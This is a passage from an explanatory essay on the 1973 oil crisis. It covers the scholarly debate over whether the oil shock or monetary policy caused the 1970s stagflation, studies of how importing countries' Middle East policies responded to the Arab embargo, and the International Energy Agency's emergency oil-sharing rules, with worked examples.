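Few oil importers escaped economic damage. Output in Britain and West Germany stagnated for three years, according to Darmstadter, and Japan's economy shrank in 1974 after decades of rapid growth. Consumer prices rose that year by about 7% in West Germany, 11% in the United States, 16% in Britain and 23% in Japan. All four countries faced the same world oil price, so oil alone cannot explain why inflation was three times as high in Japan as in West Germany.

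### Hamilton's case that oil contributed to the recession

James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that losses of oil supply helped cause many American recessions, including this one. Part of his evidence is that ten of the 11 American recessions between the Second World War and 2010 were associated with an increase in the price of oil. Of the 12 episodes of rising oil prices he lists, only the one in 2003 came without a recession.

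Such a pattern could arise if economic booms both raised the price of oil and ended in recessions. Hamilton tested this and found that earlier developments in the American economy did not predict the oil price changes before 1973. Several of the price rises followed wars and revolutions in the Middle East that the American business cycle had not caused.

To Hamilton, the lost oil seems too small to have done so much damage. He values the worldwide shortfall in the six months after September 1973 at $5.1 billion, even at $12 a barrel. American output alone fell by 2.5%, or about $38 billion, between the first quarters of 1974 and 1975. Higher energy bills do not fully explain the fall either. American consumers' annual rate of spending on energy rose by $14.4 billion between September 1973 and July 1974, less than half the fall in output.

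Hamilton therefore looks at what people stopped buying. When petrol became expensive, Americans bought fewer cars, especially the large ones that American factories made. Car workers and their machines could not quickly move to other industries, so the economy lost their output as well as the buyers' spending. Falling car production accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the 2.5% decline. He attributes much of the rest to consumers losing confidence and to people spending even less as their incomes fell. Both effects are plausible but harder to measure.

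The recession began only weeks after the embargo, which is a problem for any account that starts with the embargo. Hamilton's original paper, *Oil and the Macroeconomy* (1983), also pointed to rising oil prices and heating oil shortages in early 1973, before the recession of the following winter.

### Barsky and Kilian's case for money

Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argue that earlier loose monetary policy caused both the stagflation and much of the rise in oil prices. The US Federal Reserve expanded the money supply rapidly in the early 1970s. Other central banks bought dollars to keep their exchange rates steady, which spread the expansion abroad. Demand boomed, and prices rose after a delay. When the Federal Reserve tightened policy in early 1973 to control inflation, it set off a recession.

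*Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (Barsky and Kilian, 2002) uses a small model with no oil in it to show that money alone could produce stagflation. Some firms in the model have noticed that policy has changed, and they raise prices when demand exceeds the economy's capacity. The others assume that inflation will continue at last quarter's rate. The share of firms that have not noticed after *t* quarters is e^(−0.08*t*), so just over half still have not noticed after two years. Because many firms react slowly, output peaks about a year before inflation does, and during that year output falls while inflation is still rising.

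They then raised money growth in the model by four percentage points a year from the beginning of 1971. In one version the central bank slows money growth when inflation gets too high, and in the other it does not react.

| % a year | Output growth, early 1971 to autumn 1973 | Inflation, same period | Output growth, late 1973 to early 1975 | Inflation, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.2 | 4.9 | −1.8 | 9.6 |
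| Model, central bank reacts | 4.8 | 5.1 | −3.0 | 10.4 |
| Model, no reaction | 4.9 | 5.1 | −2.0 | 12.0 |

The match is close, but Barsky and Kilian chose how fast firms learn in the model so that its peaks and troughs would fit the actual dates. They also admit that the starting date is somewhat arbitrary. The exercise shows that a monetary explanation is possible, but the case that it is correct depends on other evidence.

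Some of that evidence is strong. The price of scrap metal nearly doubled in the year to October 1973, and the prices of lumber and wood pulp almost doubled between 1971 and 1974, though the supply of these materials had not fallen. The index of leading indicators, which forecasters use to predict recessions, peaked in January 1973. Two-thirds of the fall in consumer confidence during 1973 and 1974 came before the oil shock.

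Barsky and Kilian also argue that the rise in oil prices came from within the economy. They think demand had outgrown supply while long-term contracts held the price down. When the exporters broke the contracts in October, the price jumped to the level it would already have reached without them, and the exporters no longer needed to pump as much. On this view, higher prices and lower output were a delayed correction, and the politics of the war affected little more than when it happened. They point out that Arab producers had discussed an embargo before the war and lifted it without achieving their political aims.

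Hamilton accepts that economic conditions mattered but replies that they were the same for all exporters. Iran raised its output while its Arab neighbours cut theirs, a difference that is hard to explain by economics alone.

Barsky and Kilian say that half of the price increase came well before the embargo. Half of the increase from the June 1971 posted price of $2.29 had happened by the time the price reached $5.12, but most of that half came in a single step on 16 October, the day before the Arab ministers agreed to cut production. Their argument is stronger for this first jump, which followed months of pressure to revise the agreements, than for the second, which came after two months of cuts and panic buying.

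### Positions in between

In a comment printed with Barsky and Kilian's paper, Olivier Blanchard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed that monetary expansion had overheated the main economies by 1973. He thought 1974 and 1975 would have brought higher inflation, slower growth or both even without an oil shock. But he denied that money could explain the stagflation that followed.

His main objection is that unemployment averaged 6.4% from 1973 to 1975, well above what economists then considered normal, while inflation rose by about five percentage points. In the standard theory, high unemployment keeps inflation below what people expect, so if inflation rose anyway, people must have expected it to rise even more. But in Barsky and Kilian's model people are slow to notice inflation, so their expectations should have lagged behind it. An oil shock resolves this contradiction because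 it raises prices at any given level of unemployment.

Interest rates are also a problem for the monetary account of the recession. Short-term American rates were below expected inflation in 1974 and 1975, which made borrowing cheap. Barsky and Kilian reply that the rates people actually paid were high enough to hurt housebuilding, because legal ceilings on deposit rates drove savers away from the institutions that financed it. Blanchard doubted that such a modest increase in rates could have caused such a deep recession.

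The two sides also disagree about the kind of inflation that oil can cause. Dearer imported oil raises consumer prices directly, but it does not directly raise the GDP deflator, which covers only what a country produces itself. The deflator rose strongly after 1973 and hardly moved after the oil shocks of 1986, 1990 and 1999, so Barsky and Kilian conclude that oil did not cause the lasting inflation of the 1970s. Blanchard answers that workers ask for higher wages when fuel becomes dearer, and firms pass those wages on in their prices. In his example:

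inflation = *θx* ÷ ((1 − *θ*)(1 − *a*))

Here *θ* is energy's share of consumer spending, *x* is the rise in its relative price, and *a* is the weight that wage bargains give to current prices as opposed to last period's. With a share of 5%, a price rise of 50% and a weight of one half, inflation rises by about 5 percentage points, close to the actual increase.

However, the example assumes that the central bank creates enough money to keep output steady while prices rise, so monetary policy plays a large part in the inflation Blanchard calculates. *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation* similarly argues that, in later decades, an oil shock does not lead to sustained inflation when the public trusts the central bank to keep prices stable.

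In a 1979 book, Alan Blinder of Princeton blamed the inflation of 1973–74 on food prices, oil and the end of price controls, and he later saw little reason to change his mind. He noted that Barsky and Kilian's model also produces a low point in output in early 1987 that does not appear in the official dating of American recessions.

None of these studies can establish how much of the recession oil caused. Evidence from early 1973 suggests a slowdown was likely anyway, but the depth of the slump, and the rise in inflation while unemployment was high, are hard to explain without the oil shock. An importer that entered the crisis with stable prices and some spare capacity would probably have suffered less from the same loss of oil.

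### The harm to poor importers

Poor countries that imported oil suffered mainly from its price. The CIA forecast that importers outside the United States, Western Europe and Japan would lose about 7% of their expected consumption in early 1974, a smaller share than Europe or Japan would lose. But a country that bought 7% less oil at three times the price needed almost 2.8 times as many dollars to pay for it.

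Rich importers could borrow, and the oil exporters deposited much of their new income in those countries' banks. Poor countries had less credit and had to earn most of their dollars by exporting. Many sold raw materials, whose prices fell sharply once the rich countries went into recession. They had also been paying far more for imported food since 1972. To pay for fuel, their governments had to cut other imports, such as fertiliser or machinery, which reduced their countries' future output. In 1974 the International Monetary Fund set up a special facility to lend to countries that could not meet their oil bills.

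Being on the Arab list of friendly countries did not lower the price a country paid for oil. Even so, many developing countries supported the exporters politically. At the conference that Coates Ulrichsen and colleagues summarise, the historian Nathan Citino linked the crisis to the New International Economic Order, a programme proposed in 1974 to shift economic power from rich countries to poor ones. But he said the major oil exporters were the winners in the end.

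### Why the price stayed high

If lost supply alone had raised the price, then by the same elasticity calculation it should have fallen back to about $3 once output recovered. The recession should have pushed it lower still. Other industrial commodities became much cheaper in 1974 and 1975, but oil did not.

Barsky and Kilian conclude that OPEC had its greatest influence after the crisis, when it stopped the price from falling. Producers don't have to do much to raise the price in a tight market, because buyers bid against one another. But when demand is weak, each producer is tempted to undercut the others, and someone has to leave oil unsold to keep the price up. OPEC's members mostly avoided undercutting one another, although they had no formal system for dividing up output. Houthakker describes an informal understanding in which Kuwait deliberately produced far below its capacity, while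 Indonesia and Nigeria pumped nearly all they could.

Taxes helped hold the price up. The companies paid tax based on the posted price, so they would lose money if they sold oil for less than the tax plus the cost of production. As long as the governments kept posted prices high, the companies could not start a price war.

Blanchard cited this episode to argue against Barsky and Kilian. He argued that if OPEC was strong enough to hold the price up during a world recession, it is odd to give it so little credit for raising the price.

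The importers' slow response also helped OPEC. Most of them needed years to replace cars and power stations, and the United States and Canada kept their domestic prices below the world level. Consumption in Europe and Japan eventually weakened, and by Houthakker's account the market was slowly turning against the exporters when a revolution in late 1978 cut off oil from Iran, the market's second-largest supplier.

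## Whether the importers changed their policies

The oil crisis made the Arab producers rich, but they had cut production to get Israel out of the territories it had occupied in 1967. Only the United States had much influence over Israel. The producers therefore pressed Europe and Japan partly to get them to press Washington, as the Saudi oil minister, Yamani, and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, both said.

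After the embargo, most importing governments spoke more favourably about the Palestinians. Licklider tried to establish whether they did so because of the "oil weapon", by which he means the embargo and the production cuts together. He studied the United States, which he had to include, and four other countries that he picked for contrast. Of the Western industrial countries, Canada depended least on Middle Eastern oil and Japan most, while the Arab producers embargoed the Netherlands and classed Britain as friendly.

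He traced each country's policy on the Arab–Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982, using English-language material and interviews with officials, journalists and academics. Starting in 1967 let him see which changes had begun before the embargo. He then looked for causes other than oil, such as pressure from allies, public opinion, parliaments, bureaucracies and the convictions of individual leaders.

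### What a sanction has to achieve

Licklider follows the peace researcher Hakan Wiberg in distinguishing three effects a sanction can have. It can deny a country a good, hurt its economy or change its policy, and the target can resist at each point.

| Wiberg's term | What the sanction does | How the target can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Denies the target a significant amount of the good | Use stocks, find other suppliers, pay more |
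| Efficient | Hurts the target's economy as intended | Use substitutes, change how it produces things |
| Successful | Changes the target's policy | Appeal to national feeling, shift the cost to groups with little power, turn to force |

Most research on sanctions suggested that they rarely change a policy the target cares about. But oil looked like an exception, because industrial countries could not replace it quickly and used too much of it to stockpile easily, and several producers could afford to wait. The producers were also asking Europe and Japan for little more than statements about a conflict that neither cared much about.

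The production cuts denied importers oil and hurt their economies, but most of the harm came from higher prices, which friendly countries paid too. A government that gave in could hope for more oil but not cheaper oil, so it had less reason to give in.

Many well-informed observers nevertheless thought the oil weapon had worked. Licklider quotes Walter Laqueur, who wrote in 1974 that the cuts had enormously affected West European policy. Robert Pfaltzgraff compared Western Europe to Finland, which took care not to offend the Soviet Union. Friedman, Seabury and Wildavsky thought the embargo might have been the most decisive part of the war, because it led to a bad diplomatic outcome for Israel. Klaus Knorr listed the episode as one of only four successful cases of economic coercion, though he doubted that the embargo itself had done much.

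### The Netherlands and the European statement

Most Western governments based their policy on United Nations Security Council Resolution 242 of November 1967. The resolution called for Israel to give up occupied territory in return for peace, but left unclear whether that meant all of it or only part. It treated the Palestinians as individual refugees and did not mention any rights they might have as a people.

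On 6 November 1973 the members of the European Community met in Brussels to discuss a Dutch request to share oil, but instead issued a statement on the Middle East. They called on Israel to end "the territorial occupation" that had begun in 1967, again without specifying how much territory they meant. They also said that a peace settlement should take account of the Palestinians' "legitimate rights", without listing any. The Dutch signed the statement, then privately interpreted it differently, and other governments reportedly did the same.

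Licklider thinks the Netherlands would almost certainly have changed its policy anyway, though the Dutch public and the American government both thought the embargo had forced the change. In 1972 the Netherlands had voted for a UN resolution on the Palestinians that reaffirmed one it had earlier opposed, and the foreign minister had recommended nearly the same policy that year. But *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis*, by Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, reports that the Dutch government secretly sent Israel a substantial amount of ammunition and spare parts and vetoed a more pro-Arab policy within the European Community, which suggests that the concession was larger than the 1972 record implies. Without the embargo, the Dutch would probably have accepted a more pro-Arab statement in time, but perhaps not as soon as a month after the war began.

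The Dutch gained nothing by signing. The Arab producers kept the embargo in place, and the other Community members still refused to share oil. Licklider found no sign that the Dutch then offered the Arab states anything more.

Britain refused to send the Netherlands oil from any source, and it refused to let either the Community or the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, put a sharing scheme into effect. Edward Heath's government was in a confrontation with coal miners that led to a strike and restrictions on home heating, so it feared losing oil as well. The Netherlands' partners began to help only after the Dutch threat over gas in late November.

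Licklider counts Britain's refusal to help the Dutch as a result of the oil weapon. In an ordinary shortage, Britain would have had no status as a "friendly" country to protect and less reason to abandon an ally. The refusal did the Dutch little harm because the oil companies were rerouting cargoes.

### Britain and Canada

When the war broke out, Britain stopped arms sales to both sides. About half of Israel's tanks were British, as were many of Jordan's. Britain also refused to let the United States use its bases at home and in Cyprus to fly arms to Israel, and other Community members refused too. Licklider attributes these refusals to the oil weapon and thinks they were the only policy change that might have gone beyond words.

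The dates weaken his case. The American airlift was under way by 14 October, three days before the Arab ministers agreed to cut production. A government that refused at the start could have been acting only on fear of a cut, or a general wish to stay on good terms with the Arab states. The British ban on arms sales also came before the cuts, but it lasted until January 1974, while a similar ban in 1967 had lasted 24 hours. The oil shortage may help explain the difference.

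Licklider suggests that the oil weapon may have affected British policy more in 1967 than in 1973. The closure of the Suez Canal in 1967 cost Britain about £56 million a month, according to Prime Minister Harold Wilson. That contributed to the devaluation of the pound five months later, and so to the decision to withdraw British forces from bases east of Suez. But these effects came mainly from the canal's closure rather than from that year's brief embargo.

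Canada imported Middle Eastern oil mainly as a convenience for French-speaking Canada. In November 1973 it abstained on the annual UN resolution on the Palestinians, after voting against nearly the same text a year earlier. By abstaining, it accepted for the first time that the Palestinians had rights as a people. Paul Noble, whom Licklider cites, attributes the change to the embargo. Licklider thinks the government had probably decided beforehand, because it acted so quickly and quietly. If Noble is right, the country least dependent on Middle Eastern oil still gave way promptly. Canadian officials continued to avoid the word "self-determination" for the Palestinians, because it raised the question of Quebec.

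### Japan's statement of 22 November

Japan got 71% of its energy from imported oil in 1970. That year it was one of only four industrial countries to vote for a UN resolution calling for respect for Palestinian rights, but it was so quiet about this that Arab governments gave it no credit. On 6 November 1973 it issued a statement much like the European one, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declared Japan "nonfriendly" the next day. The Japanese government nearly panicked when the Arab ministers left Japan out of their exemption of 18 November.

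The producers apparently asked Japan to end all diplomatic and economic ties with Israel, give the Arab states military aid and press the United States to change its policy. On 22 November the Japanese government issued a second statement, which called on Israel to leave all the territory it had occupied in 1967, endorsed Palestinian self-determination and warned that Japan might reconsider its policy towards Israel. Senior officials then toured the Middle East promising aid, by one estimate as much as $3.3 billion.

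Japan met none of the main demands. It never carried out its threat to reconsider, and it seems not to have kept many of its promises of aid, perhaps because the Finance Ministry worried about the cost. The Arab producers moved it to the friendly list in December anyway.

Licklider says Japan's second statement essentially repeated earlier policy, apart from the threat. This seems too dismissive, since by his own account the statement went beyond both Resolution 242 and the European statement, and it came only four days after that exemption. The crisis also moved the decision to the cabinet from the bureaucracy, which was anxious to keep good relations with Washington. Without the cuts, Japan would have had no reason to issue such a statement that month.

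### The United States as mediator

American policy changed the most. Before the war, Washington had put little pressure on Israel to negotiate because it believed time was on Israel's side. Afterwards, Kissinger spent months arranging agreements to separate the armies.

Some official historians credit the embargo with a large effect. The State Department's *Sources for Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume E–9, Part 2* refers to a strategic situation "fundamentally altered by the success" of the embargo. Kissinger said something similar in private. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting*, he told a crisis committee soon after the Algiers summit that the Saudis had "moved us off our position of letting things take their natural course". He said the United States had taken on a major responsibility for the negotiations, as the Saudis wanted,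 and it was now the Saudis' turn to help.

But Kissinger was also telling officials what to say to the Saudis, so he had a reason to exaggerate Saudi influence. Licklider doubts that oil changed American policy much. Since long before 1973, the government had wanted a negotiated settlement that left out the Soviet Union and the radical Arab states, and Kissinger worried more about a clash with the Soviet Union than about oil. He also controlled the policy so tightly that officials who cared about oil supplies had little say in it.

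The minutes support this last point. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, warned that an expected oil shortfall of 17% would grow to 23% unless some oil was flowing before Christmas. He wanted to send a mission to King Faisal immediately. Kissinger answered that nothing could get Israel back to its 1967 borders in five weeks, and he would not send anyone until Arab envoys had visited Washington.

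The war alone would probably have led the United States to mediate. It had not expected the war, and it would have faced the aftermath and the risk of a confrontation with the Soviet Union even without an embargo. Kissinger was already working on a ceasefire when the Saudis imposed the embargo. Jewish Virtual Library's *Richard Nixon Administration*, a State Department summary, says that Arab–Israeli peace became a top priority after the war. The embargo may have made mediation more urgent, especially between Israel and Syria, because the Saudis came to insist on an agreement between those two countries.

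### Why economic harm led to so little political change

Licklider found no prominent politician in any of the five countries who changed position on the Arab–Israeli conflict during the crisis. No major party attacked its government for mishandling the crisis. None of the parties in the Dutch parliament, of which there were at least seven, argued that the government had brought on the embargo by favouring Israel, or that it should have refused to sign the European statement. Business groups in all five countries asked for a more pro-Arab policy but had little influence. Opinion polls in Canada, Britain and the United States showed little change in attitudes to Israel. Licklider found no comparable polls for Japan.

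He ranks the actions a government can take against another country by severity. The mildest is verbal disagreement, followed by better relations with the country's enemies, symbolic gestures, and finally economic and military coercion. The Arab governments wanted other states to force Israel to withdraw, which would have taken coercion. They obtained statements, closer relations and a few gestures.

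The governments he studied felt seriously threatened for only six weeks to two months, too short a time to show how they would have behaved if the cuts had deepened every month for a year.

The importers' policies continued to change after the embargo. The European Community recognised the Palestinians' right to a national identity in 1974, and in its Venice Declaration of 1980 it called for self-determination. Almost none of the Dutch, Canadian or American interviewees thought fear of another cutoff had mattered much. British and Japanese officials did consider oil supplies, but usually gave other concerns more weight. Licklider puts more emphasis on Arab wealth, because the oil exporters had become major customers for Western goods and governments avoid offending such customers. Sympathy for the Palestinians also grew, especially after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982.

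The production cuts contributed to this later change by helping to raise the price of oil, which made the producers rich. Few other sanctions could work this way, because most cost the sender money. Arab influence sometimes affected governments' actions as well as their statements. After a Security Council resolution in 1980, the Netherlands moved its embassy from Jerusalem to Tel Aviv, and its foreign minister told parliament that Arab pressure had weighed very heavily in the decision.

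### Competition through bilateral deals

Importers also tried to secure oil by offering individual producers arms, goods or aid. In January 1974 Britain agreed to send Iran about £110 million worth of industrial goods in exchange for 5 million tons of oil. France contracted with Saudi Arabia for about 27 million tons over three years.

Arms sales were part of the competition. The United States had military programmes worth $2 billion in Saudi Arabia, including $700 million to modernise the Saudi navy, but they had made little progress in more than a year. Clements complained to the crisis committee that the French defence minister had been to Saudi Arabia and that France was trying hard to take America's place. He wanted to use the stalled programmes as an opening to the royal family.

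A bilateral deal can secure oil for one buyer, but unless the producer also pumps more, it leaves less for other importers. Each new offer also encourages producers to ask for more. Kissinger warned the committee that if he bargained with the Saudis over the terms for ending the embargo, Britain and France would have an incentive to "leapfrog" the Americans, and every producer would start making its own demands.

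He therefore tried to organise the importers as a group, beginning with a conference in Washington in February 1974. But he was also considering a deal of his own. On 25 February he asked his aides for ideas about what a bilateral agreement might contain. The State Department's list of documents from the crisis, *October 6, 1973–March 22, 1974*, includes their reply, which is filed among his papers on Saudi Arabia. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a broad agreement on economic and military cooperation that June.

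### Counter-threats

American officials considered using force. In late October the White House chief of staff told Kissinger that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had talked of "putting troops in crucial states to get oil". Kissinger replied that Schlesinger was insane. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, which reproduces the conversation, also reports that Schlesinger told the British ambassador on 15 November that he no longer found it obvious that the United States could not use force, and complained that Europe had crumpled so easily. The ambassador answered that gunboats belonged to the 19th century, but the conversation worried him. On 28 December British intelligence officials completed a paper on how the Americans might use force and whether they would ask Britain to help.

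Kissinger made a milder threat in public, warning at a press conference on 21 November that the United States would have to consider countermeasures if the pressure continued "unreasonably and indefinitely". He ordered studies of possible measures, and several were ready by the end of the month. According to Time's *Energy*, Yamani replied that the Arab states could cut production by 80% instead of 25% and destroy the economies of Europe and Japan, which were America's allies. The Saudi foreign minister, Omar Saqqaf, also complained that Kissinger's threat had made the embargo harder to lift, because Israel's supporters would treat any relaxation as a victory.

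Withholding food from Arab countries was not a serious option. Dawn's *Fuel crisis* reported at the time that the American agriculture secretary had called it "completely impractical" in mid-November and had pointed out that the United States shipped little food there.

Washington's most suitable threat was to stop mediating, because the Arab states needed the United States to get Israel to withdraw. Kissinger told his colleagues that Washington had "a monopoly on political progress". The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Saudi Arabia* asked the ambassador, James Akins, to warn the Saudis that American peace efforts would end unless they soon lifted the embargo and the production cuts. But the United States had its own reasons to prevent another war, so carrying out the threat would have hurt American interests too. Kissinger kept negotiating when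 the embargo lasted into March.

### How the Saudi conditions shrank

King Faisal first demanded everything the Arab ministers had asked for in October. *Saudi Position on Lifting the Oil Embargo* (Saunders, 1974), a log of Saudi statements compiled for Kissinger, shows how far the conditions moved in three months.

| Date | Saudi condition for ending the embargo |
|---|---|
| 8 November | Israel returns to its pre-1967 borders, and the Arabs obtain Palestinian rights and their rights in Jerusalem |
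| 26 November | Israel agrees to a timetable for withdrawal, perhaps only in private |
| 14 December | The United States declares the separation of Egyptian and Israeli forces a step towards full withdrawal and Palestinian rights |
| 1 January | Egypt and Israel complete that separation |
| 3 February | Israel and Syria agree to separate their forces and start doing so |

Events were actually less orderly. The log leaves out Kissinger's private conversations. The Saudis also contradicted one another. Prince Fahd, a senior member of the royal family, made the November offer, but on 8 December Faisal again demanded full withdrawal. Yamani said in late December that the king had decided to lift the embargo after Kissinger's visit and then changed his mind.

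Some Saudi officials also tried to limit the damage to the United States. The Pentagon had lost about 300,000 barrels a day, nearly half its supply. On 7 December Yamani offered to arrange 100,000 barrels a day for the American fleet in the Mediterranean. King Faisal at first seemed opposed. When Yamani raised the idea again, Faisal did not answer, and Yamani took his silence as permission.

Faisal's main difficulty was that he did not want to act without other Arab governments. Egypt's president, Sadat, had gone to war to recover territory, and American mediation was beginning to get some of it back, so he wanted the embargo lifted. In January Sadat persuaded Faisal that the Americans were sincere. According to the CIA, Faisal's adviser Kamal Adham stressed that the king was agreeing even though the Egyptian–Israeli agreement did not mention Jerusalem.

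On 20 January Saqqaf said that Saudi Arabia would lift the embargo whatever the others did. The next day Yamani said that the Arab oil ministers had to approve it first. The Saudis suggested suspending the embargo for only 90 days, but Washington rejected the idea. Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, then asked Faisal to wait until Israel had begun to withdraw on the Syrian front too. Saunders records that Kuwait, Algeria and Abu Dhabi supported Assad. On 5 February Saqqaf complained to Akins that the Saudis had given up one condition after another while Washington put no real pressure on Israel.

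The ministers lifted the embargo on 18 March without waiting for the Syrian agreement. By then they had little to gain from keeping it. It had not stopped oil from reaching the embargoed countries, and high prices were bringing in money with or without it. Deeper production cuts would have hurt more, but the producers had already backed away from those for fear of a world depression. Egypt also wanted the embargo lifted, and only the Americans could arrange the Israeli withdrawals that Egypt and Syria were asking for.

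These shifting conditions make it hard to say exactly what the embargo was supposed to achieve. For this reason, *Making Use of the "Oil Weapon"*, an article in the journal *Diplomatic History*, objects to judging it a simple success or failure. It describes producers and importers as constantly trying to define the measures, their purpose and their legitimacy.

Kissinger was doing the same when the embargo ended. The day after the announcement, Kissinger (1974), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, advised Nixon not to let any Arab government think that an embargo could speed up American diplomacy. The ministers had said they would review their decision on 1 June. Kissinger wrote that friendly Arab governments had accepted the review to let the hardliners save face and promised to ignore it or kill the idea. He suggested that Nixon simply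 say the embargo had ended without conditions. Israel and Syria signed their agreement on 31 May, the day before the review was due.

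## The International Energy Agency and its oil-sharing rules

During the embargo, the importing governments competed for oil and left the oil companies to divide the shortage among countries. In November 1974, 16 of these governments founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and promised to share their oil in the next emergency.

### Why importers compete in a shortage

Suppose ten importing countries of equal size lose 10% of their combined supply. If they share the loss, each gets 10% less oil. If one of them makes a private deal with a producer and loses nothing, the other nine lose 11% each. If five countries do this, the remaining five lose 20% each. Each government is therefore better off competing for oil, whatever the others do. But if all ten bid equally hard, each still loses 10% and pays more for its oil.

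Staying on good terms with the producers has the same effect. A government can protect its own supplies by refusing to help an embargoed neighbour, as the Netherlands' partners did in 1973, but this leaves the neighbour worse off.

Governments can avoid this by promising to share before anyone knows who will be short, much as people insure their houses before a fire. But sharing does not create any oil. The IEA's *The History of the International Energy Agency* attributes the importers' vulnerability in 1973 more to years of optimistic and passive oil policy than to weak institutions.

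### The Washington conference and the French refusal

In a speech in London on 12 December 1973, Kissinger proposed an Energy Action Group of consuming and producing countries. Privately, he apparently first intended to create an organisation openly opposed to OPEC, according to *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex* (Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf, 2011). The Europeans and Japan, which were more vulnerable to a loss of oil than the United States, would not agree.

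The foreign ministers of 13 countries met in Washington from 11 to 13 February 1974, while the embargo on the United States was still in force. Kissinger opened the meeting by warning of a "vicious cycle of competition, autarky, rivalry, and depression" like that of the 1930s. According to the State Department, he proposed cooperation in seven areas, including an arrangement for sharing oil, research into new sources of energy, and financial help.

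A week before the Washington conference, *Nixon's Oil Talks* (1974), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said that the French did not want the conference to take decisions and insisted that the European Community remain free to make its own deals with producers. At the conference, the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, rejected the most practical parts of the final communiqué, including a joint programme through the OECD and a group of officials to continue the conference's work. The other eight Community members accepted those parts.

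On the last day, Kissinger told Nixon that the United States had obtained about "90 percent of what we wanted". The U.S. State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation* also records Nixon approving the plan to isolate the French.

Colgan and colleagues say that France stayed out of the new agency to keep good relations with the Arab countries. France also had little to gain from sharing. It was on the Arab producers' friendly list and had stood to lose far less oil than West Germany or the Netherlands, so an equal division would have taken oil from it. An article in VQR, an American quarterly, says that even the oil companies' informal sharing displeased the French, who thought their pro-Arab policies entitled them to better treatment.

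The remaining 12 governments kept negotiating, and 16 countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in Paris on 18 November 1974. They applied it provisionally from that day because some would have needed years to ratify a treaty. Norway had attended the Washington conference but did not sign, and later joined on special terms that limited its duties. The signatories set up the IEA within the OECD, so its headquarters were in Paris, although France did not join until 1992.

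### Stocks and cuts in consumption

The amended *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018) still contains the emergency rules of 1974. Each member must hold enough reserves to sustain its normal consumption for 60 days without net oil imports. The Agreement provided for a later increase to 90 days, which the members soon adopted. A country with net imports of 2 million barrels a day needed reserves of 120 million barrels at first and 180 million after the increase. Members can meet the obligation with oil stocks and, within limits, with spare oil production or equipment that can switch to another fuel.

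Members must also have plans ready to reduce consumption quickly. The required reduction depends on the size of the supply loss, which the Agreement measures against consumption over four recent quarters.

| Loss of oil supply | What the members must do |
|---|---|
| One member loses more than 7%, but the group loses less than 7% | The affected member absorbs the first 7% and the others supply the rest |
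| The group loses at least 7% but less than 12% | Every member cuts consumption by 7%, and they share the remaining loss |
| The group loses 12% or more | Every member cuts consumption by 10%, and they share the remaining loss |

The losses the CIA projected for early 1974 would probably have passed the 7% trigger, even though they include expected growth in demand and so overstate the loss as the Agreement measures it.

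### An embargo on one member

In a hypothetical group of three members, country A is a large producer, while B and C import all their oil. Producers outside the group embargo C, which loses 1.2 million barrels a day, or 30% of its consumption. That loss is only 6% of the group's consumption, so the rule for a single affected member applies.

C must absorb a loss of 7% of its consumption, or 0.28 mb/d, like the excess on an insurance policy. C is entitled to the other 0.92 mb/d from A and B, which share the obligation in proportion to their consumption.

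| mb/d | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Own production | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal net imports | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Lost to the embargo | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Sent to C | 0.575 | 0.345 | – |
| Received by C | – | – | 0.92 |
| Final loss, % of consumption | 5.75 | 5.75 | 7 |

C would have lost 30% of its oil in the embargo, but sharing reduces the loss to 7%. A and B can supply the oil they owe by cutting consumption or by using their stocks. As long as the group's total loss is below 7%, the helping countries together give up a smaller percentage than the country they are helping.

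The Agreement also covers a large region whose oil market is poorly connected to the rest of its country. The United States and Canada could use this rule for their eastern regions, which might run short even if the national loss was below 7%.

### A shortage across the whole group

Now suppose the producers also cut total output, as they did in 1973. C still loses 1.2 mb/d, but A now loses 0.3 and B loses 0.5. The group has lost 2 mb/d, or 10% of its consumption, so every member must reduce consumption by 7%. The amount each member may still use is its "permissible consumption".

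The group's permissible consumption is 18.6 mb/d, but only 18 mb/d is available. The members must take the missing 0.6 mb/d from their stocks. The Agreement divides this amount according to their reserve obligations, which depend on how much they import:

drawdown obligation = group shortfall × (member's required reserves ÷ group's required reserves)

Each member is then entitled to a certain amount of oil from current production and imports, called its supply right:

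supply right = permissible consumption − drawdown obligation

A member with less oil than its supply right is entitled to the difference, which is called its allocation right. A member with more must give up the excess, which is called its allocation obligation.

| mb/d | Country A | Country B | Country C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible consumption | 9.30 | 5.58 | 3.72 | 18.60 |
| Drawdown obligation | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
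| Supply right | 9.20 | 5.28 | 3.52 | 18.00 |
| Production plus actual net imports | 9.70 | 5.50 | 2.80 | 18.00 |
| Oil received (+) or sent (−) | −0.50 | −0.22 | +0.72 | 0 |

C receives 0.72 mb/d, less than in the first case, because A and B have also lost oil. With 0.2 mb/d from its own stocks, C can consume 93% of its normal amount, the same share as A and B.

The formulas spread the burden through cuts in consumption and draws on stocks. Since A has to cut its total consumption by 7%, including oil from its own wells, it can give up some of its imports. B and C import more, so they have to draw more from stocks. With 90-day reserves, A, B and C would hold 180, 540 and 360 million barrels, and at these rates all three reserves would run out at the same time.

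The calculation uses the reserves that a country is required to hold, whatever it actually has. If C had neglected its stocks, its supply right would still be 3.52 mb/d, and it would have to cut consumption by 12% instead of 7%. The rule for a single affected member has no such penalty, because it does not depend on the embargoed country's stocks.

If the group's loss reached 12%, or 2.4 mb/d, the required cut in consumption would rise to 10%. Members would then take only 0.4 mb/d from stocks, compared with 0.6 mb/d after the smaller loss, so the stocks would last longer. Once the drawdown obligations add up to half the required reserves, the governments must decide on further measures.

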